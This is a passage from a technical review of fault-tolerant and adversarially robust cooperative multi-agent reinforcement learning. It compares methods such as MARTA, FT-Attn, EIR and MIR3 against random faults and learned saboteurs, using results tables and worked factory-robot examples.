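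The worst-case policy is milder than its name suggests. The faulty agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{-Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value, so bad actions are more likely but not certain. An action worth 3 points less than another is about 20 times as likely. But a whole foraging game is worth at most 1 point. If $Q$ is on the same scale, the worst action is at most 2.7 times as likely as the best, and the agent would be hard to distinguish from one acting at random. Even where the values differ widely, the policy resembles the simpler of Lin and colleagues' two attacks, which did somewhat less damage than their learned saboteur.

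### Returns with and without MARTA

These are the final returns under faults, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. VDN is a form of value decomposition, and MADDPG is a learning method that can handle continuous actions.

| Game | Method and team size | Who could fail | $p$ | Without MARTA | With MARTA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | QMIX, 6 | One fixed agent | 0.1 | −54.2 | −48.2 | +11.1% |
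| Traffic Junction | VDN, 4 | Any agent | 0.1 | −40.1 | −24.9 | +37.8% |
| Foraging | QMIX, 4 | Any agent | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.94 | +44.6% |
| Foraging | VDN, 4 | Any agent | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.97 | +3.2% |
| SimpleTag | QMIX, 4 | One fixed agent | 0.1 | 395.3 | 479.8 | +21.4% |
| SimpleTag | MADDPG, 4 | Any agent | 0.4 | 267.3 | 297.5 | +11.2% |

MARTA improved the average in all six rows, though by very different amounts. The clearest gain is with VDN in Traffic Junction, where the 15-point difference is many times the variation between runs. The 6-point gain with QMIX in the same game is much less certain, because MARTA's three runs had a standard deviation of 4.7.

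The 44.6% gain in the foraging game probably has more to do with QMIX than with MARTA. Plain VDN earned 0.94 there, the same as QMIX with MARTA, even though VDN faced faults twice as often. The plain QMIX runs also had a standard deviation of 0.28, so one run that failed to learn could account for much of the gap.

The StarCraft percentages need the most care to interpret. On a map with three marines a side, MARTA raised the average return from 1.14 to 2.45 in one comparison, a gain of 114.9%. The largest StarCraft gain that Mguni and colleagues report is 116.7%. In Lin and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, a team that won nearly all its games earned about 20. If the scale is the same here, a team that earns 2.45 still loses almost every game.

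MARTA's Switcher can slow learning a good deal, though it did so in only one of these six cases. Mguni and colleagues also summed the test returns over all of training, a measure that rewards early progress. For QMIX in Traffic Junction, the total was 42.1% worse with MARTA, even though the final return was better. For VDN in the same game it was 38.8% better, and in the other two games MARTA improved the total with every method.

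Team size also mattered. In the foraging game with $p=0.2$, MARTA did worse than plain QMIX in teams of two and overtook it as the team grew to four. Mguni and colleagues attribute this to the smaller team having no spare member, but that should lower both methods' scores and doesn't explain why MARTA's were worse. A more likely reason is that a well-timed fault leaves the one surviving agent with nothing useful to do, so it learns little from the fault, as happens when a saboteur is too strong.

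### What the ordinary teams had seen

The ordinary teams also met faults in training, which makes the comparison fairer. According to the settings that Mguni and colleagues list for the three original games, these teams trained with members that acted at random, at moments that did not depend on the task, whereas the MARTA teams trained with worst-case actions at moments the Switcher chose. The table therefore compares a learned trigger with a random one, but the faulty behaviour differs too, so the results do not separate the benefit of better timing from the benefit of more harmful faults. A cleaner test would keep the same Adversary and change only the trigger.

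It is also unclear whether both kinds of team faced the same faults in testing. The settings list all these comparisons as aligned, meaning each team should face the kind of faults it trained with. Taken literally, this means the ordinary teams were tested against random actions and the MARTA teams against worst-case ones. MARTA would then have won despite a harder test, which would make its gains more impressive but harder to measure. If both faced worst-case actions, the ordinary teams were at a disadvantage because they hadn't trained with those faults.

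In a further Traffic Junction experiment, plain QMIX deteriorated rapidly as faults became more frequent, while QMIX with MARTA held steady. In another, MARTA's team did worse when the test faults differed from those in training than when they matched. According to the revised version, it still failed less often than ordinary teams under such mismatches. So training with faults at critical moments seems to help with unfamiliar faults, but a team still does better when it has trained on the faults it faces.

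Mguni and colleagues also recorded where the Switcher caused faults in Traffic Junction. The faults clustered at the junctions and at the points where cars enter and leave, where a single failure can cause a pile-up or hold up other cars. This fits the intended behaviour, but random faults would also cluster there to some extent, because every car has to pass through an entry point and most pass through a junction. The number of faults per visit to each place would be better evidence.

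### Comparisons with other robust methods

Mguni and colleagues report that MARTA outperforms existing methods, including M3DDPG, which trains each agent against small harmful shifts in its teammates' actions. A fault in MARTA's tests replaces the whole action, which M3DDPG does not prepare agents for. The comparison is therefore more informative about the difference between small errors and complete failures than about the value of choosing when a fault occurs.

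The comparison with EIR, the method that Li and colleagues developed for Byzantine failures, is more informative. EIR's agents form beliefs about which teammate is bad. MARTA matched EIR when the same agent was faulty throughout and beat it when the fault moved between agents, roughly as one would expect from the two designs. EIR assumes that one member is bad for the whole episode, so evidence about that member stays useful. If the fault moves from robot 3 to robot 1, a belief that robot 3 is faulty is out of date, whereas MARTA's agents had trained with faults that move.

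This result supports using MARTA against malfunctions that come and go in different team members. It does not show that MARTA protects better against sabotage, because the faults in the test did not come from a best-response attacker trained against the finished team. Mguni and colleagues describe the faults as non-strategic. In the first version of their paper, they made the stronger claim that MARTA counters all five kinds of attack listed in an earlier survey of the field, although their experiments only replaced the actions of a faulty member.

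### Does constant attack make teams too cautious?

The main argument for a selective Switcher is that a team becomes overly cautious when a saboteur attacks at every step. Mguni and colleagues add that real failures are usually sparse and that practising harmless ones wastes the team's capacity to learn. A small example shows that the argument is sound in principle.

Suppose a factory robot can pass a part to a colleague on the open floor or carry it alone. Passing it earns 1 point if the colleague works and 0.3 if it fails, while carrying it alone earns 0.6. In the doorway, following close behind a colleague earns 10 points if the colleague works and 2 if it fails, while waiting until the doorway is clear earns 8 either way. If the colleague always fails, the robot should carry parts alone and wait at the doorway. A Switcher with $c=1$ would attack only in the doorway, because a failure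 there loses the team 8 points, compared with 0.7 on the open floor. The robot would learn to wait at the doorway but keep passing parts on the open floor, which earns 0.4 points more than carrying them alone when everyone works.

Earlier results give this claim some support. In the simulated factory of Phan and colleagues, loyal agents that trained with saboteurs learned to keep away from everybody. StarCraft teams trained with WALL, which attacks only briefly, played slightly better than ordinary teams when nobody attacked. But the two methods differ in much more than how often they attack. Mguni and colleagues base the claim on earlier work on two-player games, whose results may not apply to teams.

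MARTA's own results give surprisingly little support to the idea that frequent attacks are harmful. In the first version, $c$ was zero unless stated otherwise, so the Switcher incurred no penalty for causing faults. The revised version repeats the gains of 44.6% in the foraging game and 21.4% in SimpleTag, so these apparently come from runs without the penalty. If so, they show that a team can benefit from an attacker that picks its victim well, and they even count slightly against the idea that frequent attacks are harmful. All the returns in the table come from games with faults, whereas excessive caution would show up most clearly in games without any.

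Mguni and colleagues varied the cost $c$ in Traffic Junction. A higher cost led to fewer faults, as intended, but they note that it may also make the team less robust. To test directly whether constant attack makes teams too cautious, one would train otherwise identical teams with several values of $c$ and compare their scores with and without faults. If it does, a moderate cost should raise the score without faults and lower the score under attack only slightly.

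Penalizing the Switcher for each failure also leaves the team unprepared for some sabotage. In the example above, the Switcher never spoils a pass, because each spoiled pass does less than 1 point of harm. The team therefore never learns to stop passing parts to a colleague that keeps dropping them. A saboteur faces no such penalty. If it spoils twenty passes in a shift, the team earns 6 points from those parts instead of the 12 it would have earned by carrying them alone.

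## Detecting a bad teammate, or relying less on all of them

If a robot's teammate keeps dropping parts, the robot can work out which teammate is at fault and stop passing parts to it, or it can pass fewer parts to every teammate. Identifying the faulty teammate lets the robot keep the benefits of working with the others, but collecting the evidence takes time. Passing fewer parts to every teammate requires no evidence, but it gives up some teamwork even when none of them has failed.

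### Attention to teammates' information

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use attention to discount unreliable information from teammates, with weights that the network recalculates at every step. Their method, FT-Attn, turns each agent $j$'s observation and action into a list of numbers $e_j$, which three learned matrices then transform. For agent $i$, the weight on teammate $j$ and the combined information from all teammates are

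$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big(\tau\,(W_q e_i)\cdot(W_k e_j)\big)}{\sum_{r\neq i}\exp\big(\tau\,(W_q e_i)\cdot(W_k e_r)\big)},\qquad m_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,W_v e_j.$$

The product $(W_q e_i)\cdot(W_k e_j)$ scores how useful agent $j$'s information is to agent $i$, $\tau$ is a scaling factor, and the exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose $\tau=1$ and a factory robot's scores for its three colleagues are all 1, so each gets a third of the weight. If one score falls to −3, that colleague's weight drops to about 1% and the other two rise to nearly 50% each. FT-Attn runs four of these calculations in parallel and feeds the results to the critic.

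Geng and colleagues' test game has three agents that must cover three landmarks, but only one agent sees where the landmarks really are. This reliable agent stays the same throughout training, changes between episodes, or changes within an episode. These are the average rewards, where closer to zero is better:

| Method | Same agent | Changes between episodes | Changes within an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
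| No sharing (MADDPG) | −54.00 | −58.67 | −63.44 |
| Sharing all observations | −39.95 | −51.42 | −60.98 |
| Learning who should share (MADDPG-M) | −39.73 | −43.34 | −43.91 |
| FT-Attn | −40.89 | −42.75 | −42.48 |
| Always sharing the correct observation | −39.26 | −43.44 | −41.25 |

Sharing everything works only if the reliable agent never changes. FT-Attn performs nearly as well as ideal sharing in all three cases, though hardly better than MADDPG-M. It is unclear how FT-Attn achieves this, because the published formulas use attention only in the critic, which is not used after training, and give each policy only its own agent's observation. MADDPG, which fails, also limits each policy to its own agent's observation.

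Shi and colleagues use attention in both the critic and the policies. Their program marks crashed agents, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect a crash, only how to respond to it. When an agent fails, the program replaces every number in its observation with a value far outside the normal range before the critic receives it. The program also gives each working agent a label for every teammate: "normal", "out of communication range" or "fault". The extreme values disrupt the critic's training, and attention limits the damage by shifting weight away from them.

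Paying more attention to a failed teammate is sometimes the right response. In Shi and colleagues' recovery task, agent 2's policy put all its attention on the position of the failed agent 3 until it had collected the resources there, then turned back to the target of the chase. The attention weights reflect how useful a piece of information is, not whether its source can be trusted. Neither experiment included a saboteur, but one that sent plausible data and carried no fault label would probably get the same weight as a loyal teammate.

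### Detection from behaviour

Without a label, a detector has to rely on behaviour. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looked for bad members among simulated traffic lights that exchange learned messages. Some lights were stuck on one phase, some received inverted or noisy queue data, and others switched to the same phase in a coordinated attack. After each run, the program summarised how each light moved between situations and actions, and how its use of messages differed from a standard pattern. A standard anomaly detector then ranked the lights by how unusual they were.

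Murimi measured success by the probability that a bad light ranks as more suspicious than a good one, where 0.5 is chance. In a grid of 25 lights with 10% bad, combining the two kinds of evidence scored 0.843 against inverted data, while behaviour alone scored 0.917 against the coordinated attack. With 100 lights, the combination scored 0.982 against both stuck lights and the coordinated attack. No single kind of evidence was best in every case. Murimi notes that coordinated attackers may act so consistently that they look less uncertain than isolated faults. None of the attackers had learned to avoid detection, so a saboteur that tries to look normal could be much harder to find.

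### A belief about each teammate

In EIR, the method Li and colleagues developed for Byzantine failures, each agent $j$ starts an episode with a hidden type $\theta_j$, which is 1 if a saboteur controls the agent and 0 otherwise. A loyal agent uses its own history $h$ to form a belief about these types and bases its actions on that belief.

The difference from earlier attack training lies in which probabilities the team uses. If $V_\theta$ is the team's expected return when the types are $\theta$, the two objectives are

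$$\underbrace{\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\Big[\min_\sigma V_\theta\Big]}_{\text{prior belief}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid h)}\Big[\min_\sigma V_\theta\Big]}_{\text{updated belief}}$$

Game theorists call the first *ex ante* and the second *ex interim*, and EIR stands for "ex interim robust". A team that acts on the prior has to find one compromise between working with loyal members and guarding against each possible saboteur, whereas one that updates its belief can change its behaviour as evidence comes in.

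An exact update requires knowing how every teammate would act, which an agent doesn't know after training. Li and colleagues therefore train a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from step to step, to estimate the belief $b_j$ that agent $j$ is bad. During training the simulator knows the true types, so the network can learn by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\theta_j\log b_j-(1-\theta_j)\log(1-b_j).$$

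If agent $j$ is a saboteur, a belief of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a belief of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes incur a large loss. The policy takes the belief as an extra input.

Half of the training episodes have no saboteur. In the other half, one agent, chosen uniformly at random, is the saboteur. The saboteur learns alongside the team but updates its policy five or ten times as often, depending on the game, to stay close to its best response to the team.

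### One freezing robot and one patient saboteur

Suppose robot 1 starts a shift believing that there is a 70% chance that all its colleagues are loyal and a 10% chance for each of the three that it is the bad one. Bayes' rule updates the odds that robot 3 is bad after an observation $x$:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}{P(\text{loyal}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{loyal})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{bad})}{P(x\mid\text{loyal})}.$$

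A loyal robot stands still in 20% of steps, for example while queueing, and a frozen robot stands still in all of them. Each motionless step therefore makes the odds that a robot is frozen 5 times higher. After one such step, the odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36%.

Now suppose robot 3 is a saboteur that behaves exactly like a loyal robot for 20 steps. Each action is equally likely from either kind of robot, so the ratio is always 1 and the belief stays at 10%. At step 21, robot 3 stops in the doorway just as robot 1 follows with a part. A loyal robot does this 2% of the time and the saboteur always does, so the odds rise by a factor of 50.

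In the earlier doorway example, robot 1 earned 10 points for following close behind a colleague that worked, 2 for following one that failed, and 8 for waiting. If robot 1 believes the colleague will fail with probability $b$, following earns $10-8b$ points on average, so it should follow only if $b$ is below 25%.

| What robot 3 has done | Belief that it is bad | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | Follow |
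| Stood still for one step | 36% | Wait |
| Stood still for two steps | 74% | Wait |
| Stood still for three steps | 93% | Wait |
| Worked normally for 20 steps | 10% | Follow |
| Then stopped in the doorway | 85% | Wait, but the points are already lost |

A robot that acts on the prior alone would keep following robot 3 even after robot 3 had stood still for three steps. If the prior were 30%, it would wait for every teammate, including those that had worked perfectly all day. Updating the belief avoids both mistakes with the frozen robot, but it comes too late to stop the saboteur's first attack. The figures are calculated as if each motionless step were separate evidence, but a queueing robot usually waits for several steps in a row, so a real robot should become suspicious more slowly.

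Assuming a single attacker also means that evidence against one robot lowers suspicion of the others. If robot 2 stands still for three steps, the belief that it is bad rises to 93%, and the belief that robot 3 is bad falls from 10% to about 0.7%, though robot 3 has done nothing to earn this trust. A saboteur could exploit this by boxing in a loyal teammate so that it looks frozen. Li and colleagues regard several attackers and intermittent attacks as straightforward extensions, but they did not test them.

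### What a saboteur gains by hiding

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, acting on the updated belief does at least as well against a worst-case saboteur as acting on the prior. The proof assumes that there are finitely many types, that each has some probability at the start, and that no agent's type changes. Under these assumptions, the belief converges to the truth. The proof does not establish how long convergence takes, and a shift or a battle may end first. The belief can't converge to the truth about a saboteur that perfectly imitates a loyal member, but the saboteur also does no harm while it imitates.

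Hiding therefore works against the saboteur's goal, because it did useful work during the 20 steps in which it looked loyal. A saboteur that needs to spoil many deliveries to do serious damage will reveal itself early, but if one well-timed stop is enough, it can wait for that moment and lose little by waiting.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* shows that even an unlimited record may not be enough to learn which plan is safe. In its model, a central controller plans everyone's actions and sees the rewards and the true state, but hidden members may replace their own planned actions. Suppose a hidden member could ruin plan A in one factory and plan B in another, but always acts as planned in both. The two factories produce the same records, so no algorithm can tell from them which plan is safe. The paper proves that, in at least one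 of two such situations, the total gap between the controller's worst-case return and the best possible worst-case return grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

More encouragingly, the same paper's learning method brings the team's average return up to at least the best level the team could guarantee under attack, apart from a gap that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. The method does not need to identify which teammates are compromised.

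### EIR under worst-case attack

Li and colleagues trained each team five times and attacked every member in turn with a best-response attacker. In all three test games, EIR came close to the highest score possible under attack and did as well as an idealised version given the saboteur's identity. It also matched ordinary MAPPO without an attack.

In the simplest game, two agents play 100 rounds in which they have to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. An agent with a loyal partner can succeed every time, but against a saboteur the best it can do is choose at random, as in the example of the two aisles, for a score of 50. The belief matters because the agent has to work out which kind of partner it has before it can choose between these two ways of playing.

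A version of EIR that acts on the prior alone, without the belief network, did worse. In StarCraft, its marines sometimes stepped back from danger in time but spread their fire over two enemies. Its wounded marines also fell back when the saboteur advanced. With the network, EIR's marines concentrated their fire, and a healthy one moved forward to shield two weak ones.

These attackers could have learned to hide their intent if that had helped them, but a saboteur in these games gains little from a good reputation. In the StarCraft battle, four marines face three and the saboteur cannot shoot its teammates, so the loyal three still have an even fight if they ignore it. In the foraging game, Li and colleagues switched off collisions, so the saboteur could not block anyone's way. A saboteur that can block a doorway at the right moment would be a harder test of the belief network.

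### A penalty for relying on what others do

MIR3, the method in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, trains the team without any failures. At each step it subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$r_t-\lambda\sum_i I(h_i;a_i).$$

The mutual information $I(h_i;a_i)$ measures how much agent $i$'s history reduces the uncertainty about its next action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a robot uses the north and south aisles equally often. If its history always determines which one it takes, the mutual information is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If it chooses by tossing a coin, the mutual information is zero. It is also zero for a robot that always goes north. Real histories are too varied for an exact calculation, so the program estimates an upper bound with a separate network.

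A bad teammate can mislead a loyal agent only through what that agent observes. If the agent's actions depend little on its history, changing what it observes has little effect on what it does. By Pinsker's inequality, if the mutual information between the agent's history and its action is $I$, the probability of any action after a given history differs from its overall probability by at most $\sqrt{I/2}$ on average. For $I=0.02$, that is 10 percentage points.

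This limits the harm a bad teammate can do by misleading others, but it doesn't stop a robot from physically blocking a doorway. The average also covers only histories that occur in normal operation, and a saboteur can steer the team into rare situations where its members may depend on one another much more.

The MIR3 paper proves that the penalised reward is a lower bound on an objective that combines ordinary and worst-case performance. The proof assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all possible groups of attackers. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold and that the bound can be loose. The proof also drops the reward the team earns under attack, which is valid only if that reward is never negative. The theorem gives a reason to use the penalty, but a designer cannot use it to work out how many points a saboteur could take from the team.

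### MIR3 in StarCraft and on real robots

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. They tested teams against best-response attackers on six StarCraft II tasks, using both MADDPG and QMIX as the underlying learning method. MIR3 was more robust than M3DDPG and the other methods tested, all of which prepare for attacks during training, including when two team members were saboteurs. Its performance without attacks did not suffer. The other methods had done well against the attackers used in their training but did badly against the new ones.

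Under attack, ordinary MADDPG marines followed the saboteur forward without shooting and died. MIR3's marines did not follow it and kept concentrating their fire. Most of the other robust teams did not follow it either, but they no longer concentrated their fire. With nine marines against eight, all the methods did worse, and even MIR3's marines sometimes failed to pick the same target.

The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to ten small wheeled robots, which had to gather in one place in a 2 by 2 metre arena while a saboteur tried to disrupt them. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method. Its robots gathered without being drawn away, but the saboteur misled at least one member of every other robust team. Robots trained with ordinary MADDPG failed to gather at all. Some of MIR3's advantage may come from coping with the real robots'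 noisy sensors and imprecise motors.

In simulation, MADDPG's robots had learned to form a tight group and wait for stragglers, so they kept waiting for a saboteur that never joined them. MIR3's robots chased the saboteur, although they had never encountered one in training, so the penalty had evidently not taught them to ignore all their teammates. When MIR3 ran on real robots, they gathered but did not chase the saboteur.

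### When the penalty suppresses useful teamwork

In principle, the penalty removes a habit only if it exceeds the reward the habit brings. Suppose a robot can tell from a colleague's position which of two aisles is clear. Using this information raises its chance of scoring a point from 0.5 to 1, so it gains 0.5 points on average and incurs a penalty of $0.69\lambda$. The robot should ignore its colleague only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.72.

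In practice, teamwork collapsed at a far smaller weight. On the map with four marines against three, raising $\lambda$ to 0.0005 made the MADDPG team more robust and slightly better without attacks, but above 0.0005, performance collapsed both with and without attacks. This is surprising because the exact penalty should be small. A marine has about ten actions, so its mutual information is at most $\ln 10\approx2.3$. With four marines and $\lambda=0.001$, the exact penalty would be at most 1.4 points over the longest allowed episode of 150 steps, while a win in StarCraft experiments of this kind is usually worth about 20. Either the estimated mutual information is much higher than the true value, or the penalty disrupts learning before the marines have found any teamwork whose rewards outweigh it.

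The weight MIR3's developers chose for this map, 0.0005, is therefore at the edge of the collapse. They picked it by comparing performance with and without an attacker, so a designer who wants to set $\lambda$ the same way has to build an attacker, even though training with MIR3 doesn't require one.

The penalty should do the most harm in tasks where members act on subtle signals from one another. In Hanabi, a hint is useless unless the partner's next action depends on it. Detecting failures is another such task. A robot that notices a frozen teammate and takes over its bench is acting on its history, which the penalty discourages. A robot trained without failures also has no chance to learn how useful this response is.

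### Visible faults and hidden saboteurs

Identifying the faulty member is usually a good way to handle random faults. A frozen or erratic member is soon easy to spot, and the others can keep working together closely until then. They may also need to know which member has failed so they can take over its work. Identification works less well if faults move between members, as the comparison of EIR with MARTA suggests.

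Identifying a hidden saboteur by its first attack is enough only if that attack does limited damage. Suppose robot 1 follows the same colleague through the doorway 20 times in a shift, and the colleague has a 10% chance of being a saboteur that strikes on the first pass. Waiting every time earns 160 points. Following until the colleague attacks, then waiting on every later pass, earns 200 points with a loyal colleague and $2+19\times8=154$ with a saboteur. The average is 195.4, so the robot should trust its colleague at the start. If the first attack instead wrecked the robot's load and that pass scored −500 points, following would earn only 145.2 on average, and the robot should wait from the beginning.

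A factory could therefore use beliefs on the open floor, where one dropped part matters little, and rely less on everyone at the doorway. MIR3 can't make this distinction directly, because it penalizes information equally everywhere. Its developers also expect it to lose its advantage when there are only a few possible attackers, since a team can then train against each of them thoroughly. They did not compare it with EIR, so there is no direct evidence on which copes better with a saboteur that hides.

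## Whether tolerance of one kind of failure carries over to the other

A designer might train a team with random faults, which are easy to simulate, and hope that it will also cope with a saboteur, or train it against a saboteur and assume that ordinary breakdowns will then do little harm. Checking either assumption requires training one team without failures, one with random faults and one against saboteurs. Each team then needs to be tested without failures, with random faults and against a best-response attacker trained against that particular team. Most of the experiments that come close to this design leave out the fault-trained team, so they cannot show whether training with random faults helps a team cope with a saboteur.

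### Measuring transfer

Suppose the nine tests gave these invented scores:

| Training | No failure | Random faults | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| With random faults | 9.5 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Against saboteurs | 8.5 | 8 | 6 |

Under sabotage, the attack-trained team earns 5 points more than the ordinary team, and the fault-trained team earns 1 point more. Fault training therefore brings a fifth of the benefit that training for the actual threat would bring. If $J_O$, $J_F$ and $J_A$ are the scores of the ordinary, fault-trained and attack-trained teams under sabotage, the transfer from random faults to sabotage is

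$$\frac{J_F-J_O}{J_A-J_O}=\frac{2-1}{6-1}=20\%.$$

In the other direction, the attack-trained team gains 2 points under random faults and the fault-trained team gains 2.5, so the transfer is 80%. A negative figure would mean that training on one kind of failure had made the team worse at handling the other. The measure becomes unreliable when even training on the kind of failure being tested hardly helps, because it divides by the gain from that training, which is then close to zero.

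For a fair comparison, the random faults and the saboteur must affect the same number of members for the same length of time. Otherwise, a saboteur that controls two robots all shift will seem more harmful than a single robot that wanders for ten steps, whatever the team has learned. The training settings must match too. Li and colleagues ran more than 82,000 experiments and found that settings such as the learning rate and the type of network affected results more than the choice of learning algorithm did in 9 of 18 tasks. If a designer tunes the attack-trained team carefully but leaves the fault-trained team on its default settings, the comparison may mostly measure the difference in tuning.

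The team needs the test without failures because training with faults can improve its general play, as it did for some of the StarCraft teams that Zhao and colleagues trained with their coach. If fault training raises all three scores by a point, the team may have become better at the game without becoming more tolerant of failure.

An average score measured without failures can also hide situations in which healthy agents fail to cooperate. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) searches for such situations by comparing the agents' forecasts. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. If one expects 100 and another expects 20, they may be about to work at cross purposes, though they may also be seeing different parts of the situation. The method, DisQ, computes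 this gap for a proposed starting state and runs the episode only if the gap exceeds a threshold. In most of the configurations tested, it exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic search without it.

DisQ does not measure transfer, because every team member works as intended. It also checks only the start of an episode and needs access to each agent's value estimates. But starts like these would be a useful addition to a transfer test. If a team loses from a start even when all its members work as intended, a loss from the same start with a saboteur is weak evidence of the sabotage's effect.

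### Choosing the attackers

Training new attackers for every team takes a lot of computation. With four robots per team, three kinds of training and five runs of each kind, a tester needs 60 attackers, one for each robot in each team. In the paper that introduced RADAR, Phan and colleagues recommend a shared set of test agents instead. All teams then face the same opponents, which makes their scores comparable, and the tester can reuse the set as often as needed, even during training.

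An attacker trained against one team may be harmless to another, which is the weakness of a shared set. For example, the matrix game that Li and colleagues used to test EIR has two equally good conventions in each state. In the state that calls for matching actions, suppose team A always plays 0 and team B always plays 1. A saboteur trained against team A plays 1, which ruins every round for A but matches B's action. Li and colleagues note that fixed strategies sometimes scored well in their tests by this kind of chance.

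Teams also need to be tested against attackers they did not train with. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, tested five kinds of team in four games, each against the same ten attackers. Three of the teams had been trained against attackers using earlier methods: EIR, RAP and Gen-Maxmin, which allows for attackers with only partial control of a member. In eleven of the twelve combinations of these three teams and four games, at least one other attacker did more harm than the one the team had trained with, and in the twelfth there was a tie. In five-unit StarCraft battles, the Gen-Maxmin team won 64% against the attacker it had trained with but none against an attacker trained for a different team.

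This is partly because a team spends its whole training adapting to its own attacker. Kazari and Dán also point out that attackers can get stuck on a strategy that no small change improves, even though a very different one would do more harm. A newly trained attacker could get stuck in the same way, so a tester should train several against each team.

Simple scripted attackers are a useful check on learned ones. *Learning to Contest* tested its teams against a newly trained free-rider and a script. In its main game, six agents decide at every step whether to claim a unit of a resource. An agent that claims alone gets the whole unit. If several claim, a fraction $w$ is wasted and they share the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has collected least so far.

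The trained free-rider claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of the game and then claimed about 65% of the time, when the others had little time left to retaliate. The script claimed at every step. When $w$ was high, the script took more than the trained free-rider. A perfectly trained free-rider could have copied the script, so its training had apparently missed a better strategy. The paper therefore reports the worse of the two results for each team.

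A tester of factory robots could pair a team in turn with a robot that freezes, one that moves at random and one that blocks the doorway, then compare the results with those for a robot trained to sabotage the team. The saboteur could have chosen any of these behaviors, so if the team does worse with one of them than with the saboteur, the saboteur's training missed a more damaging strategy.

### Random replacements in the simulated factory

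In the study that introduced ARTS, Phan and colleagues compared how well random and learned replacements expose a team's weaknesses. They trained each kind of team 50 times. For each comparison, they drew 50 random pairs of a trained team and a set of replacements, and ran 100 episodes with each pair. They measured the proportion of loyal agents that finished their tasks rather than the total reward, which falls anyway when fewer loyal agents are working.

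Replacing teammates with random agents produced the fewest failures. With most kinds of learned saboteur, more than 60% of the loyal agents failed to finish, and in teams of eight the figure reached 71%. But those teams contained six saboteurs, while the random test used four random agents, so the larger number of bad members could account for some of the extra failures.

The averages also include teams that would have failed anyway. One of the six kinds of team, independent learners trained without saboteurs, never got a single agent to finish in the eight-agent factory. It contributes about 17 percentage points to the average failure rate for every kind of replacement. Averaged over the other five kinds, the 71% would be about 65%, and the rate for random replacements would fall as well.

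When saboteurs made up no more than half of the team, teams trained with QMIX kept more than half of their loyal agents productive, even if they had trained without saboteurs. When saboteurs made up three quarters or more, teams trained without them never got more than half of their loyal agents to finish, while teams trained with that proportion of saboteurs did well. A test with only a few saboteurs might therefore have missed much of the benefit of training with them.

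In one case, preparing for a severe failure did not prepare a team for a mild one. In the eight-agent factory, independent learners trained with six saboteurs got more than 60% of their loyal agents to finish when at least half of the team was hostile, but did rather poorly when fewer than half were. They may have learned to keep away from everyone, which works poorly on crowded belts shared with agents that are trying to finish their work.

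Phan and colleagues found evidence that learned saboteurs are a tougher test, but they did not train a team with random replacements, so their results do not show how such a team would have done on that test.

### Disturbances to teams trained without failures

Li and colleagues compared random and deliberate disturbances on a much larger scale, using simulations of robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They ran 82,620 experiments, with 27 tests for each trained team, which implies about 3,060 trained teams.

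Six of the 13 disturbances changed what agents did. If $\pi$ is an agent's normal policy and $\hat\pi$ is the disturbing one, the agent follows the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi+\varepsilon\,\hat\pi.$$

The disturbing policy was random, greedy (it tried to pick the worst action at each step) or learned (it was trained to do as much harm as possible over the whole episode). It affected either every agent with $\varepsilon=0.1$ or a single agent with $\varepsilon=0.2$. The other disturbances altered observations, also randomly or deliberately, or changed the physical environment.

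Tolerance of one kind of failure did not reliably carry over to another. A team that withstood disturbed actions in all its members could fail when one member's observations were wrong. The learning method also mattered. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and a related method coped better with disturbed observations.

These results are a reason not to judge a team by a single kind of test, but they provide little evidence about transfer between kinds of training, because the teams had trained without failures. Training with random actions may teach a team a habit that also helps against learned ones, even though a team that tolerates random actions without such training may be weak against them. The main finding is also about what the disturbance changes and how many agents it affects, rather than whether it is selected at random or by a learned attacker.

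The disturbances are also much weaker than the loss of a whole member. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the disturbing policy determines about one action in five. If blocking a doorway takes five actions in a row, the probability that the policy controls all five on a given attempt is $0.2^5$, or 1 in 3,125. A learned attacker with so little control cannot carry out most plans, which makes it more like a random fault.

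Disturbing all agents instead of one also changes how many actions are replaced. In a team of ten, disturbing every agent at $\varepsilon=0.1$ replaces an average of one action per step, while disturbing one agent at $\varepsilon=0.2$ replaces an average of 0.2. This could explain some of the difference that Li and colleagues found between the two cases.

They also found that teams that cooperated well tended to withstand mild disturbances better, but that this link weakened as the disturbances became stronger. So a good score under mild random faults may mainly show that a team plays well.

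### From sabotage to random faults

In principle, tolerance of malicious teammates carries over to random failures more easily than the reverse, because a team scores at least as well when a member fails at random as when that member is the worst possible saboteur. However, that guaranteed minimum score is sometimes low.

Li and colleagues' evaluation of EIR came closest to the full test. They compared it with an ordinary MAPPO team and several others, using the same code, network structure and settings for all. In StarCraft and the foraging game, each of the four members misbehaved in turn, giving 20 attacks per method over the five training runs. The misbehaving member acted at random or was controlled by either a best-response attacker or an attacker trained against a different method. In further tests, it kept its own policy but received deliberately altered observations.

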